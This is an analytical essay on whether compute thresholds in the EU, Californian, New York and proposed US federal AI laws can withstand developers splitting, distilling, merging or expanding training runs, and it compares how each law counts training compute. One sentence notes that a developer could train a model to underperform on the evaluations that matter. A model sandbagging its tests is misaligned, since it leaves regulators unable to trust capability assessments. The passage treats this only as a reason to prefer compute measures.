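# Whether size thresholds in AI regulation can resist deliberate splitting and evasion

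## How size thresholds work and why dividing an activity can avoid them

A size threshold is a quantity above which a legal duty applies. The legal scholar Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) collects American examples. The Americans with Disabilities Act binds only employers with 15 or more workers, and at the time he wrote, a company had to register under the Securities Exchange Act once it had more than $10 million in assets and 500 or more shareholders. Since 2023 governments have applied size thresholds to artificial intelligence, measuring size by the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on the most powerful models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)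 records.

When a legal duty applies only above a certain size, dividing a large activity into smaller parts may avoid it. This is called splitting, or salami-slicing. A builder might put up a housing estate in two phases, each too small to need an environmental assessment. A bank customer might deposit cash over three days instead of one to stay below a reporting threshold. A company that trains AI models might divide the training into stages, spread it over several firms, or leave some of it uncounted. AI regulators have barely begun to deal with such conduct, which environmental and financial regulators have faced for decades.

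### Why legislators exempt the small

The economic case for a threshold rests on fixed costs. A factory that must fit a scrubber to its smokestack pays the same for installation whether it runs at full output or half, while the good the scrubber does depends on how much smoke passes through it. Bradford put this into a formula. Let FC be the fixed cost of complying, a the further cost per unit of size, b the benefit to the public per unit of size, and S the size of the firm or transaction. Regulation costs more than it yields when FC + aS > bS, which is to say when

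S < FC / (b − a).

Suppose a duty costs every firm $200,000 plus one cent per dollar of sales, and prevents harm worth three cents per dollar of sales. For firms with sales under $10 million, the duty costs more than the harm it prevents, so they should be exempt. Bradford showed that costs and benefits need not rise at a constant rate for this to hold. If there is a fixed cost, and the benefit shrinks to nothing as size does, some exemption makes sense. But he also counted the costs of the exemption itself. The regulator has to police it as well as the rule, firms have to find out whether they qualify, and some will spend money to qualify. Those costs lower the size below which firms should be exempt, and in some cases they mean there should be no exemption.

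For AI models, the practical advantages matter at least as much. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, pointed out that a developer can easily calculate training computation from the model's specifications, and can estimate before training begins whether the duties will apply. Cloud companies can check the total without seeing the developer's code or data. A computation threshold also spares small actors, because computation is expensive. Assuming an optimistic rental price, Heim and Koessler estimated that the hardware for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million, which is more than most university laboratories can afford.

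Testing what a model can do would track risk more closely, but it is a poor way to decide whom a law covers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, notes that evaluators have no standard method, get reliable results only after training, and could be misled by a developer who trains a model to do badly on the tests that matter. Both works therefore recommend using computation as a first filter to bring models above the threshold to the regulator's attention, followed by closer study to determine which safeguards each model needs.

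### The parts of a threshold

Debate over a threshold focuses on the number, but a drafter has at least five other choices to make, and a gap in any of them can let someone avoid the threshold by dividing an activity.

A threshold needs a measure, ideally of the thing that does the harm, such as tonnes of pollutant. Where that is hard to observe, Bradford allows a proxy, such as a factory's sales in place of its emissions. Training computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a survey of statutory definitions, warns that nested proxies easily stop serving their purpose, because the people a measure governs start trying to change the measured number. What the measure omits also matters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing regimes all attach duties to computation used in training and none to inference,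 the computation a model uses when it answers a request.

A size threshold also depends on the regulated unit, the thing whose size counts, such as a firm, a site, a share offering or a model. For AI, it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, further training of a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With less computation, the result would have been only a derivative of the original model.

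A size threshold needs a period over which size is measured. Pollution rules commonly count emissions per year, and the EU's Digital Services Act counts average monthly users. Training a model has no natural period, so the drafter must say when the count starts and whether it stops at release.

A threshold also needs a rule about whose activity counts toward the total. Bradford offers, purely as an illustration, an exemption for price-fixing by firms that collectively control less than 5% of a market. The word "collectively" means that the firms' shares are added together. If the exemption instead applied to any firm with less than 5%, twenty conspirators with 4.9% each could fix prices across 98% of the market and all be exempt.

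Finally, thresholds differ in what happens when a model crosses them. The full duty may apply at once or increase in tiers. Crossing may be conclusive or, as under the EU's AI Act, raise only a presumption. A law may also add a second test. In May 2024, SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough computation that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations that year. The final version dropped this test and covered only models that exceeded both the computation threshold and a cost of $100 million. As *Legal Considerations* observes, the early version guarded against covering too little in future and the final one against covering too much. The joint test would have helped developers trying to avoid coverage, since more and more large training runs would have fallen below the cost threshold as hardware prices fell.

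### When dividing pays

A firm gains by dividing an activity when

C > D + p × F.

Here C is the cost of the duty the firm escapes, and D is the cost of dividing the activity, including delay and any loss of quality. F is what the firm loses if the regulator catches it, including the fine and the cost of late compliance, and p is the probability of being caught.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the duties on a large model would cost a developer $6 million. Dividing the work would cost $1 million in extra engineering and carry a 10% chance of a penalty costing $20 million in all, so the expected penalty is $2 million. The expected cost of dividing is therefore $3 million, which saves the developer $3 million. If better reporting raised the chance of detection to 30%, the expected penalty would rise to $6 million and the expected cost of dividing to $7 million, more than the cost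 of the duties.

Where the law does not forbid dividing an activity, F is zero and only D deters the developer, which in the example would spend $1 million to save $6 million. An aggregation rule specifies when separate parts must be added together before they are compared with the threshold. Once the parts count as one, dividing them removes no duty, so C falls to zero and the developer has no reason to spend anything on D. Tiered duties also reduce C, but by less, because a firm just under the line then saves only the difference between two tiers.

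Bradford reasons in a similar way, but without a term for penalties. He argues that the true cost of a regulation to a firm is the cost of its cheapest response, and reorganising may be cheaper than complying. In his example, five small firms merge because one large firm can comply more cheaply than five separate ones. The same logic can lead a large firm to break up. Bradford cites the economists Brock and Evans, who argued that exemptions encourage larger businesses to become inefficiently small in order to qualify. The public then loses the protection the duty would have given, and the money spent on dividing the business produces nothing useful.

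### Evasion, avoidance and efficiency

Firms can end up below a threshold through evasion, avoidance or ordinary efficiency, and these deserve very different treatment. In evasion, the duty applies but the firm hides the facts or ignores the duty. For example, a developer might spend 1.2×10^26 operations on a run and report 8×10^25. In avoidance, the firm arranges its work so that the duty as written does not apply, while the activity that worried the legislature continues much as before. Ordinary efficiency means using less of whatever the law measures for reasons that would exist without the law, such as cutting electricity bills.

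Whether splitting an activity counts as evasion or avoidance depends on how the law is drafted. Suppose a developer trains one model in three runs and reports none of them because each is below the reporting threshold. This is at most avoidance if the threshold applies to each run separately, but it is evasion if the law requires developers to add the runs together. A legislature can therefore turn much avoidance into evasion by writing a clearer rule, without requiring proof of intent.

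Separating avoidance from efficiency is harder, because the difference lies partly in purpose and most business decisions have several purposes. Motive matters less when a law measures the harm directly. A plant that halves its emissions to get under a threshold has halved its pollution, which is what the legislature hoped for. When a law measures a proxy instead, a firm can reduce the proxy without reducing the harm. Dividing an activity doesn't reduce even the proxy's total, because it only spreads the same amount across smaller parts.

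### What training compute is

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer gives the model a stretch of data, compares the model's prediction with what actually follows, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places.

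The total number of operations is easy to confuse with the machine's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, with the chip's operations per second corresponding to the car's speed. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 such chips a full year. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

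For language models there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token, plus about four to work out how the parameters should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP. Training the same model on 45 trillion tokens would take 1.08×10^26 FLOP, just over the executive order's threshold.

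A developer can train a model on 45 trillion tokens in one pass or in three instalments of 15 trillion, and the total is the same. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during training and can resume from a saved copy. Splitting a factory into three is expensive, but when a single developer pauses and resumes training, the cost of dividing (D in the inequality) is close to zero. Other ways of dividing cost more because someone has to make separately trained parts work together.

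### The 2024 claim that compute is hard to circumvent

Heim and Koessler nevertheless listed resistance to circumvention among the advantages of training compute. They argued that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, less computation produces a less capable model, so a developer who trains with less to escape the law ends up with a weaker and less risky model. By contrast, a developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else. They knew that better algorithms would lower the computation needed for a given capability, but called this "natural progress rather than active circumvention attempts", expected it to be gradual, and advised regulators to update their thresholds.

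The argument is sound, but it concerns a developer that uses less computation. Three runs of 4×10^25 operations use as much computation as one run of 1.2×10^26, and the relation between computation and capability gives a developer no reason to avoid counting them separately. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* likewise calls a threshold difficult to circumvent, but concedes that companies might find creative ways to account for their use. It also mentions proposals to monitor computation below the threshold for structuring and outsourcing.

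The condition about a given algorithm has also turned out to matter a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 operations would miss these models even if nobody were trying to avoid it.

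### Five test cases

Five invented cases separate these problems. All assume a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Case | Facts | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | One developer trains a model in three consecutive runs, each continuing from the last. | 4×10^25 per run; 1.2×10^26 together |
| B | Three companies with a common owner each train a model, then combine the resulting weights into one. | 4×10^25 per company; 1.2×10^26 together |
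| C | A developer trains a large model (the teacher) and does not release it. It trains a smaller model (the student) on the teacher's outputs and releases that. | Teacher 2×10^26; student 3×10^25 |
| D | A company further trains an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It has no connection with the original developer. | Original 9×10^25; addition 2.5×10^25; 1.15×10^26 together |
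| E | A developer trains a model in a single run. Through better methods it matches models above the threshold. | 5×10^25 |

Case A depends on whether the rule regulates the training run or the model. Case B also depends on whether the rule combines the computation of separate companies, because no single company has performed more than 4×10^25 operations. Case C involves distillation. The teacher model exceeds the threshold but is never released to the public, while the student's own training falls far below the threshold, even though much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. A drafter has to decide whether to count the teacher's computation toward the student's total, and whether to impose separate duties for an unreleased model.

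In Case D, the two companies have no common owner or plan. If their amounts should be counted together, someone must still be responsible for meeting the duty, and the original developer may not know that the second company exists. Case E involves no division, so there are no separate amounts for an aggregation rule to combine.

Each arrangement could have an innocent explanation. Developers train in stages to check a model before they spend more on it, and they distil large models because small ones are cheaper to run. A regulator who looked only at the computation could not tell whether a developer had those reasons or had chosen the arrangement to stay under the threshold.

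## How AI laws count training compute

A law that sets a threshold for training compute also needs a rule about which operations count. The EU and California both add up compute across the stages of training, so a developer gains little by training one model in instalments. They differ in how they treat merged models, training data generated by other models, and work by outside companies.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25

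The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It imposes its heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

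Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to compare, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The five test cases assume a threshold of 10^26, so their figures must be divided by ten to apply the EU rule. Case A becomes three runs of 4×10^24 operations, or 1.2×10^25 in total.

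Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly explains "cumulative". The total includes all compute that a developer uses before release on activities "intended to enhance" what the model can do. The recital's examples are pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

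A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must prove this, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards to make the case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

Under Article 51, a model with top-level capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class however little computation it took, so the efficient developer in Case E could face the full duties at 5×10^24 operations, below the 10^25 threshold. But the duty to notify the Commission currently depends on computation alone. Unless the Commission designated the model, that developer would have to classify it without having crossed a threshold that requires notification.

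Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Large training runs need planning and reserved hardware, so the Commission expects a provider to estimate total compute before pre-training begins, and to keep monitoring its use if the estimate is below the threshold. In Case A, a developer that plans all three runs from the outset has to notify around the time of the first. A developer that decides on the third run only after finishing the second has two weeks from that decision. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so F in the earlier inequality can be large.

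### What the Commission adds to the total

The Commission defines a single model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts too. This resolves Case A and stops a provider from splitting a model by sending the later stages to another firm.

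As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This is firmer than the recital, which refers to activities "intended" to enhance capabilities, because a developer could dispute its intent more easily than it could deny that a training stage improved the model.

Synthetic data shows how much the rule can add. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation that produced it, including whatever it threw away. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 20 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 2 trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is

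2 × (4×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 1.6×10^25.

The data alone would put the new model over the threshold. If the provider had to count only the tokens it kept, the figure would be 1.6×10^24.

A developer that combines the weights of several models, by averaging or another method, must also count the computation used to train each of them. Likewise, a developer that starts from existing weights instead of random ones must count the computation used to produce those weights. In Case B, with the figures divided by ten, the merged model's total is therefore 1.2×10^25. The Commission's count depends on which weights were used, not on who owns the three companies. Ownership matters only in deciding who the provider is. When a consortium has a model built for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would assess each case.

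It remains unclear whether training after release counts. The recital stops the count at deployment, but the guidelines tell providers to monitor their cumulative compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle". If a developer releases a model at 9×10^24 operations and crosses the threshold through further training the following month, the Commission's approach would count that training, but the developer could argue that the recital excludes it.

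### What the Commission leaves out

Some of the exclusions are uncontroversial. Providers do not have to count evaluations or other tests that do not improve the model, or calculations they repeat only to save memory. They may also leave out auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

Compute used for failed experiments is harder to classify. The Commission excludes research whose only contribution is what people learned from it, along with synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. But discarded samples count if they belong to a batch from which the developer kept something. Suppose a developer generates ten batches, uses one and discards nine. All ten count if they were a single search for good data, but only one counts if they were ten separate experiments, nine of which failed. The guidelines give no test for distinguishing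 the two cases, so applying the counting rule still requires deciding what counts as one project.

Publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the internet. That reason makes sense for data published by others, but the exemption also covers data that the developer generated and made public itself, where the reason applies poorly.

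The largest omission is in distillation, where a provider need not count the computation that trained the teacher, or "parent", model. In Case C, with the figures again divided by ten, training took 2×10^25 operations for the teacher and 3×10^24 for the student. The student's total includes its own 3×10^24 and the operations used to generate its training data with the teacher, but not the 2×10^25 used to train the teacher. The student therefore stays below the threshold unless the generated data was very large.

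There are two possible answers to this, but neither is secure. The first is to treat the student as a later stage of the teacher, which would already put it in the systemic-risk class. The guidelines offer some support for this, because they name distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends, and they give "model" a broad meaning as a result. But the express exclusion of the teacher's training would then have little effect when one company makes both models. The second is for the Commission to regulate the teacher directly. The Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which according to the guidelines can include using it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". The guidelines do not settle whether training a commercial student is such a process.

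### Models that another company modifies

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation that trained the original. In Case D, with the figures divided by ten, the original took 9×10^24 operations and the addition took 2.5×10^24, or 28% of that, so the second company is not a provider. The first company neither made nor commissioned the addition, so the addition does not count toward its model, which stays below 10^25. The modified model took 1.15×10^25 operations in total, but under the working test nobody has to notify the Commission about it.

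This can happen whenever the original model took more than 7.5×10^24 operations to train, because adding a third to that figure gives exactly 10^25. Successive modifications by different developers could raise the total further. But the one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still find that a smaller modification changed the model's capabilities significantly.

The outcome changes if the second company neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original took. The Commission then uses a fixed limit, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The Commission generally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose above 10^23. The original in Case D does not have systemic risk, so the limit falls to about 3.3×10^22, and the second company's addition is 75 times that. The company becomes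 a provider because the original developer did not publish how much computation it used, and it still could not work out whether the modified model had passed 10^25.

### The 30% margin

Providers may estimate their compute by any method, so long as the figure is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". Let R be the reported figure and T the true one. The margin allows T to be as high as 1.3R. A provider that puts its total at 9.9×10^24, just under the threshold, may therefore have used as much as

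1.3 × (9.9×10^24) = 1.287×10^25,

or about 1.29×10^25. Had the Commission measured the margin against the true figure instead, the upper limit would have been R/0.7, or 1.41×10^25.

The margin exists because providers have to make estimates before training ends. One of the two methods in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. A provider can only estimate that share in advance. If it expects 39% and gets 50%, the true total is 28% above the estimate, which is an honest mistake within the margin.

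The Commission's guidelines, read literally, might let a provider that believes the true figure is 1.2×10^25 report 9.9×10^24, since that number is accurate to within 30%. The Commission's stated reason for the margin is evidence against this reading, and Article 51 has no margin. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, so its records could show that it believed the true figure was higher. Still, the guidelines do not limit the margin to forecasts. Requiring a second figure after training, with a smaller margin of error, would remove most of the problem, since the developer would by then have records of its chip use.

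Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, but the guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, which removes another source of discrepancy.

In April 2026 the European Commission's Q&A page on the guidelines still gave the threshold as 10^25, the notification period as two weeks and the test for modifiers as one third. The Commission has the power to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

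### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. The law, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) "or other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In Case A, the three runs add up to 1.2×10^26 operations, so the model is covered.

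The duties can begin before the total reaches 10^26. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The developer in Case A is therefore a frontier developer from its first run if it already plans the other two. If it decides on them later, the status begins then. Proving when it made that decision would mean looking at budgets and hardware reservations.

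The same words are hard to apply when more than one company does the work. In Case D, the first company used 9×10^25 operations and the second added 2.5×10^25. The total is 1.15×10^26, so the modified model can plausibly qualify as a frontier model. But if a company must itself have used more than 10^26 operations to bear the duties, neither company qualifies, and the model has no frontier developer under California's law. A regulator could reply that the second company "used" the original computation by building on its result. That reading would serve the law's purpose better, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "used".

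Case B raises this problem more sharply. Each of the three companies used 4×10^25 operations, and combining the weights takes very few more. SB 53's definitions do not mention merging, and they refer to "the original training run" in the singular. Common ownership does not cause the companies' compute to be added together, because the legislature included affiliates only in the revenue test. A court would notice that the drafters knew how to add affiliates together and did so only there. Under that test, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, even through intermediaries. A wealthy parent therefore cannot avoid the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, by training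 its models in a subsidiary that earns nothing, but it might avoid the law altogether by training them in three subsidiaries.

California's SB 53 handles the teacher in Case C better than EU law does. At 2×10^26 operations the teacher is a frontier model, and its developer is a frontier developer whether or not it releases anything. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. The definitions do not mention distillation or synthetic data, so the student, with 3×10^25 operations of its own training, is not a frontier model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others, so releasing the student would not trigger any duty that depends on deployment.

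The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, the 2.5×10^25 operations added in Case D would have fallen short of the 3×10^25 needed to produce a new covered model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature made the most direct attempt to deal with distillation. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's computation cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million per 10^25 operations, the teacher in Case C would cost $140 million and the student $21 million, so both would have been frontier models under the Act. The student's coverage depended only on its origin and cost,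 so regulators would not have had to estimate how much of the teacher's computation it had inherited.

Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. A developer that distils models should check the amended definitions to see whether the clause still applies.

Illinois followed with SB 315. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the bill combined the transparency duties of the California and New York laws with third-party audits, and applied only to the very largest developers. The auditors check whether a company is following its own safety policies, which need not involve checking its compute total. If audits begin only after a company accepts that the law applies to it, they will miss any company that has used its own compute count to conclude that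 it is exempt.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed them on companies that supply computing power. Developers therefore keep the count of training compute that determines whether they have any duties.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

Congress has not set a threshold of its own. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed one in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal would cover developers that make models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic added that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

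When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it.

By October a draft bill was circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop the release of a model that posed a catastrophic risk. This makes the compute count more important, because a developer has only a modest reason to avoid a duty to publish documents but a much stronger one to avoid a court order that keeps its product off the market.

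David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced in part, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but argued that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that the burden would fall most heavily on smaller firms, while richer laboratories could absorb it, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

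Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered the general charge in August, during an earlier argument about whether safety rules protect large companies from competition. In a post quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". He also said the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

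The framework's threshold consists of a compute test and a financial test, and Sacks's objection is much stronger against the compute test alone than against both together. He makes the same point as Bradford, that a fixed cost burdens a small firm more. Many start-ups can afford the hardware for 10^25 operations, which costs about $7 million, and more will be able to as prices fall. But the framework exempts a start-up that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research, however much compute it uses for training. Sacks would be right about "most of Silicon Valley" only if the bill dropped or weakened the financial test, or if most of Silicon Valley grew large enough to meet it.

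The comparison with 10^27 also looks weaker given Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26. Those models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold and may even be below it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt them along with the start-ups.

The financial test changes what a developer would gain by splitting. A company with $5 billion in AI revenue would have to bring all its models below 10^25 to escape, which is harder than trimming one. It might do better to put training in one firm and revenue in another. SB 53 addresses this by including affiliates in its revenue test. Anthropic's framework does not mention affiliates or specify which stages of training count, so a bill would have to do both.

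The bill's prospects may improve soon. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled as of 30 November, but Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### The counting rules compared

| Rule and threshold | Counts | Leaves out | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
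| EU AI Act with the Commission's guidelines: 10^25 | Every stage from the large pre-training run; non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples; merged and inherited weights | Training of a distillation teacher; public synthetic data; failed experiments; reward models; evaluations | Training after release; whether a student is a new model; whether an unreleased teacher is on the market |
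| California SB 53: 10^26 | Original run; fine-tuning; reinforcement learning; other material modifications | Affiliates' computation, although their revenue counts | Synthetic data; merged weights; an original run by another company |
| New York RAISE Act, text of June 2025: 10^26 and $100 million | Large models; models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million | Cheaper distilled models | Superseded in part by the later amendments |
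| Anthropic's federal framework: 10^25 and a financial test | "Training FLOP" | Developers below both financial limits | Which stages count; distillation; affiliates |

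## How far capability can be raised without adding to the counted compute

Adding up every stage of training stops a developer from escaping a threshold by dividing a run, but the developer can still get more capability out of each counted operation or use operations the law leaves out. Lawmakers chose compute because of scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. If a developer can reach the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a threshold of 10^26 operations lets through a model that would otherwise have taken 10^27.

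Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated the effect of four methods: training an existing model further, reusing one model to teach another, enlarging a small model, and spending more computation when the model is used. For a model built from an earlier one, they borrow a ratio from the researcher Matthew Barnett:

saving = A / C.

C is the computation the developer spends on the new model, and A is what it would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. The paper warns that its estimates rest on experiments that were not designed to measure savings. Most of those experiments also used models far smaller than any that the thresholds cover.

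### Further training of an existing model

Further training saves no computation, so it helps a developer stay under a threshold only if the law does not count the added compute. The EU and California count it, but Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether it counted.

Counting every addition would burden a great many people for little benefit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, and at the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest addition that makes a measurable difference. They started from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.15 as compute C rises. Because the loss figures in their data had a standard deviation of about 1%, they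 required a fall of 2% before they would call an improvement real. The necessary increase in compute is

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4%. They rounded this up and recommended counting further training once it exceeds 15% of the original, in one instalment or several. The addition in Case D is 28%, so it would count, although it falls short of the European Commission's one-third test.

The calculation assumes that the extra training works like more pre-training. A footnote in the same paper mentions a method, UL2R, that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

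### Reuse and distillation

Distillation reduces the counted compute, by up to about tenfold according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Orca, a small model trained on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's computation. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, a language model from 2018. Pistillo and Villalobos found similar figures for two related methods in reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, and the new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. "Reincarnation", which builds on an earlier agent, took 10 to 15 times less computation to match that agent but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

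Tenfold is probably too high an estimate of the compute saved by distilling language models. Orca and TinyBERT are being compared with their teachers, and a student a tenth the size of its teacher may also perform worse. According to the research group Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its compute, a roughly thirtyfold saving. Part of that saving comes from the slightly lower standard, since a model trained from scratch to meet it would also have needed less compute than BERT. A fairer comparison is with an undistilled model that performs equally well. The best distilled models that Pistillo and Villalobos report used 60% less compute than such a model, a ratio of 2.5.

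Whether the student in Case C performs like a model above the threshold depends on the ratio used. The student took 3×10^25 operations, so it reaches the threshold at a ratio of about 3.3. At 2.5, it would perform like a model trained from scratch with 7.5×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. At 10, it would perform like one trained with 3×10^26, more than the 2×10^26 used to train its teacher. That ratio is implausible here because distillation does not normally lift a student above its teacher.

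Someone also has to train the teacher. The developer in Case C uses at least 2.3×10^26 operations in all, more than twice the threshold, so it would make little sense to build a teacher merely to keep the student's count low. Distillation takes few resources when the teacher already exists or belongs to another company. A team of six developed Orca, for example. Developers also distil for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch AI notes that Meta used its large Behemoth model to train the smaller Llama 4 models.

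Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could impose its duties on the student whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold, or set a threshold ten times lower for any model built by reuse. Tying the student to its teacher, as New York's legislature did in its 2025 text, is the better rule, because if reuse reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of only 2.5, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover students no better than models trained from scratch with 2.5×10^25. But this rule would miss a student that surpasses a teacher below the threshold, which is possible with kickstarting.

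### Expansion of a smaller model

A developer can enlarge a trained model by copying its parameters into part of a bigger one and then continuing to train. The bigger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the computation. With a saving of 76%, training from scratch would take 1/(1 − 0.76), or about 4.2, times as much computation, but that result comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier. The same method saved 39% on one language model and 60% on another, and several other methods saved between 22% and 52%.

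In one experiment, training the small model took 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged model matched an ordinary one while using about half as much compute. Counting the compute behind inherited weights, as the EU does, would barely change the total in such a case. The main drawbacks for the developer are extra engineering and the risk that a method tested on small models will save less compute on a large one.

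Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a threshold of 5×10^25 for expanded models, or 2×10^25 to be cautious. To apply it, a regulator would have to know how each developer had set its model's starting weights. It is also hard to see why this method should have its own threshold when other training improvements, some just as effective, do not. A developer that expands a model uses less computation, and would want to do so even if there were no law.

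### More computation when the model is used

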